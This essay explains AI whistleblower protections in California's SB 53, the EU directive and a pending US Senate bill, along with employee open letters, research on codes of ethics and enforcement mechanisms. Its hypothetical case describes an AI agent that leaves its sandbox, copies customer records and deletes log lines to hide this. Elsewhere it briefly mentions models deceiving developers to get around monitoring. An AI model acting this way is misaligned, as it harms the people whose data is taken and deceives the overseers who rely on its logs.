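California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to silence them. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Shifting the burden of proof matters in cases like the disputed dismissal, because the company has most of the records.

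Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can report problems anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a problem (Plural Policy's bill summary). The company must update the employee every month and give its directors a summary every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). This makes it hard for a manager to hide a report, though directors may still decide to do nothing.

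The main weakness of SB 53 is its threshold for reports of danger. Unless a report is about a breach of the Act itself, it must concern a "catastrophic risk". Section 1107 of the California Labor Code defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. One of these is a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. A warning from an engineer who expects 20 deaths would not meet the threshold. The Act also protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect a colleague from another team who notices the same problem.

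The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers covers far more people, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. But it protects only people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists, and a danger may not be a breach. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release widens this gap. Japan's whistleblower law is similarly limited to conduct that carries a criminal penalty or administrative fine under listed statutes, and the Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties.

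The main US federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill from three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Chuck Grassley.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and volunteers | Current and former employees and contractors |
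| What they can report | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law in a listed field | A breach of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and some people inside the company | The employer or a regulator, in either order | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and some people inside the company |
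| Whether they can tell the press | Not covered | Covered if earlier reports failed or the danger is imminent, and in a few other cases | Not covered |

The US Senate bill would protect an engineer who reasonably believed that her company had failed to deal with a serious danger, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers, and that the courts have not required a catastrophe. An employee who won a case under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights or force disputes into arbitration. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no reward, unlike the US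 programme for reports of securities fraud.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but adds that it is unclear what Congress will do about AI.

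### An engineer finds an undisclosed incident

Suppose an engineer in California maintains the software that a large developer uses to run evaluations. While looking for a bug, she finds that an agent left its sandbox four months ago, copied 3,000 customer records from a small travel company, and deleted the lines of its log that showed this. Somebody repaired the sandbox, but nobody told the travel company.

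She should first write down what she found, when she found it and where the company keeps the records. She should not copy the customer data or take files home, because that could break the law and give her employer a legitimate reason to dismiss her.

She then reports the incident through the internal channel and asks whether the company has told the victim and the state. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm. It is unclear whether this incident qualifies. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. But the Act also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The deleted log lines are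 good evidence of deception, but the greater risk is harder to show.

If the company has still done nothing when the first monthly update arrives, she can go to the attorney general. She should see a lawyer first. She maintains test software, so she may not be one of the employees SB 53 protects. California's general whistleblower law may be a better basis, because it protects any employee who reports a reasonably suspected breach of the law. Her report should therefore describe the break-in and the company's silence about it, as well as the danger from the model.

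The travel company needs the information most urgently, since its customers may already be at risk. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists the victims of an incident among the people an employee can safely tell. She can ask the attorney general to inform the company. If she calls the company herself or talks to a journalist, SB 53 doesn't protect her.

In Paris she would have somewhat better options. The AI Act probably exempts the test, but the directive also covers EU rules on personal data and network security, which the incident may well have breached. If she told the regulator and it took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), she could go public and keep her protection.

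Sayidali and colleagues raise the harder case of a hypothetical employee who warned the government about OpenAI's sandbox before the July attack on Hugging Face. She would have had no breach of the law to report, and it is unclear whether she would have had any protection.

### What employees have said together

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six did not give their names, as The Hill reported. They wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked companies to:

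- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter has had more success with legislators. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel, though an internal one, and limits agreements that silence staff. American legislators have not taken up the demand about going public, which is absent from both SB 53 and Grassley's bill.

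"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a much larger effort with a different purpose. It asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

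The number of signatures rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

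thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the wide support to careful drafting. People could sign if they wanted governments to prepare to slow AI development, even if they thought it was too early to do so. The drafters also avoided the word "pause" and any full account of the threat. The letter therefore shows that many insiders want an emergency brake, but not how many would use it now.

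The letter was also safe to sign at most companies, since it revealed nothing about any employer and senior executives had signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The share in 2024 was 46%. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity rather than punishment, but companies should not assume that staff will speak freely just because their leaders agree with them.

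Letters can also help employees find out what people at rival companies think. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a separate letter on military AI, alleging that US officials were pressing each company to give way by suggesting the others would. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as saying that this tactic works only "if none of us know where the others stand". But a joint letter is a poor way to report a specific incident, because few colleagues will know the facts and asking them to sign may reveal who is complaining.

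### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The best-known experiment on the ACM code found no effect. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then responded to 11 dilemmas, each time choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

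The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between those who saw the code of ethics and those who did not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during inspections. By the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) would have written such software, as would 21 of the 56 who did not (38%).

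Murphy-Hill, quoted by NC State (2018), said that the team was "unable to find any effect", which is a more cautious claim than saying the code has no effect. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one answer, compared with 59% of those who did not see it. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is wide, from −6 to +31 percentage points. The study would probably have detected a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller but still useful one.

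The comparison group had also read about ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the ACM's code adds to a general appeal to ethics. The researchers checked whether students had opened the ACM code, but not whether professionals had. Participants reported what they would do, without pressure from a deadline or a manager.

McNamara and colleagues found that familiarity with a real case did seem to matter. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would have written the software. Students who follow such news may be more conscientious anyway, but real cases are easy to teach, and the incidents of 2026 provide several.

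Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of managers and business students. Several found fewer unethical decisions when participants had a code, and others found no effect. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño of studies of unethical choices at work, found no detectable effect from having a code once other influences were taken into account, but fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one. Those studies were largely surveys, so well-run organisations may be more likely to enforce their codes and also have fewer unethical choices for other reasons.

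More recent evidence suggests that a specific promise can help. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), Zickfeld and colleagues had about 21,500 people play a tax game for real money, and most of them first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A tax game is very different from work in an AI laboratory, but a team could try the idea with little effort. For example, before a release, the person responsible for testing could sign a statement that the report includes every failed run.

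### Mittelstadt's objection

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI principles had borrowed their form from medical ethics without the conditions that make medical ethics work. He identified four differences:

- **Shared aims.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health. AI developers mostly work for companies, and have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect.
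- **Professional history.** Medicine has built up detailed norms of good practice over centuries. AI developers come from many fields and have no long tradition of this kind.
- **Proven methods.** Hospitals have committees, case law and training that turn principles into decisions. AI had few tested equivalents.
- **Accountability.** A doctor can lose the licence to practise. Nobody needs a licence to develop AI.

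He also argued that general agreement on principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. The drafting of Japan's 2017 guidelines supports him. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), one of the drafters recalls that computer scientists in the group thought humans would be unable to control future AI, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The group settled on abstract wording that both sides could accept. This may be why the 2017 principle of controllability omits the words "by humans".

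According to the same study, the JSAI's ethics committee began after critics called a 2014 cover of the society's journal sexist. The cover showed a drawing of a female robot holding a broom. The committee's eventual guidelines mention discrimination but not sexism. The study calls Japan's approach "ethics-washing on a national scale", which is harsh because the drafters openly called their texts provisional.

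Elizabeth Seger partly defends general principles in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepts that they are a poor starting point for design rules, but thinks they can still influence the culture in which developers work. A junior engineer who objects to a dangerous test can point to a text that her employer has endorsed. This is plausible, but the experiment on the ACM code does not support it.

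The argument about accountability is the most dated. Since 2019 the EU has introduced fines, and China has made ethics review compulsory for some projects. Standards on controllability and documentation have also improved the methods. But the laws mostly bind organisations, and there is still no licence to revoke if a researcher hides a failed test. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. That would be difficult because anyone can train a small model at home, but a government could start by licensing the few people who approve tests and releases at the largest companies.

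The difference in aims between medicine and AI development is the hardest to remove. A doctor treats the patient, but someone who builds a credit model for a lender works for the lender, and the applicant may want the opposite result. Medicine has commercial conflicts too, but its rules establish whose interests should come first.

### Who can detect and punish a breach

| Mechanism | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish it | Main weakness |
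|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from the ACM or IEEE | Colleagues who complain | The society | An expelled member can keep the same job |
| Rejection of a paper | Reviewers, from what the authors submit | The conference | It does not reach unpublished work |
| Audits under Illinois' SB 315 | An outside auditor | The state | The auditor depends on access and honest records |
| Fines under the EU AI Act | The AI Office and national authorities, which can demand documents | The same authorities | The Act exempts most testing before release |
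| White House accord | The company and its outside auditor | Nobody, under the accord | It is voluntary |

Incidents are hard to detect under all of these mechanisms, since even developers have overlooked break-ins during their own tests. A reviewer or regulator who sees only what a company submits could easily miss an incident like the one the engineer found. Good whistleblower protection would therefore make every mechanism in the table work better.

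The size of the penalty matters too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is a small cost for a company that spends billions on computing. Under the AI Act, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would go further than California. It would require two outside audits a year and allow penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that it would also override state rules on AI development for three years. If passed as drafted, it could replace much of SB 53 and SB 315, so critics have reason to check whether the federal duties are at least as strong.

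The legislators behind three state laws called the 2026 incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as "morally binding".

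The auditor is the most useful part of the accord, provided that it can see internal tests and report to someone other than the company's management. Without a penalty in the accord, a company that ignored a bad audit would mainly risk its reputation. If the company falsely claimed in public to follow the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might also bring a case against it for deceiving consumers, even if the underlying danger broke no law.
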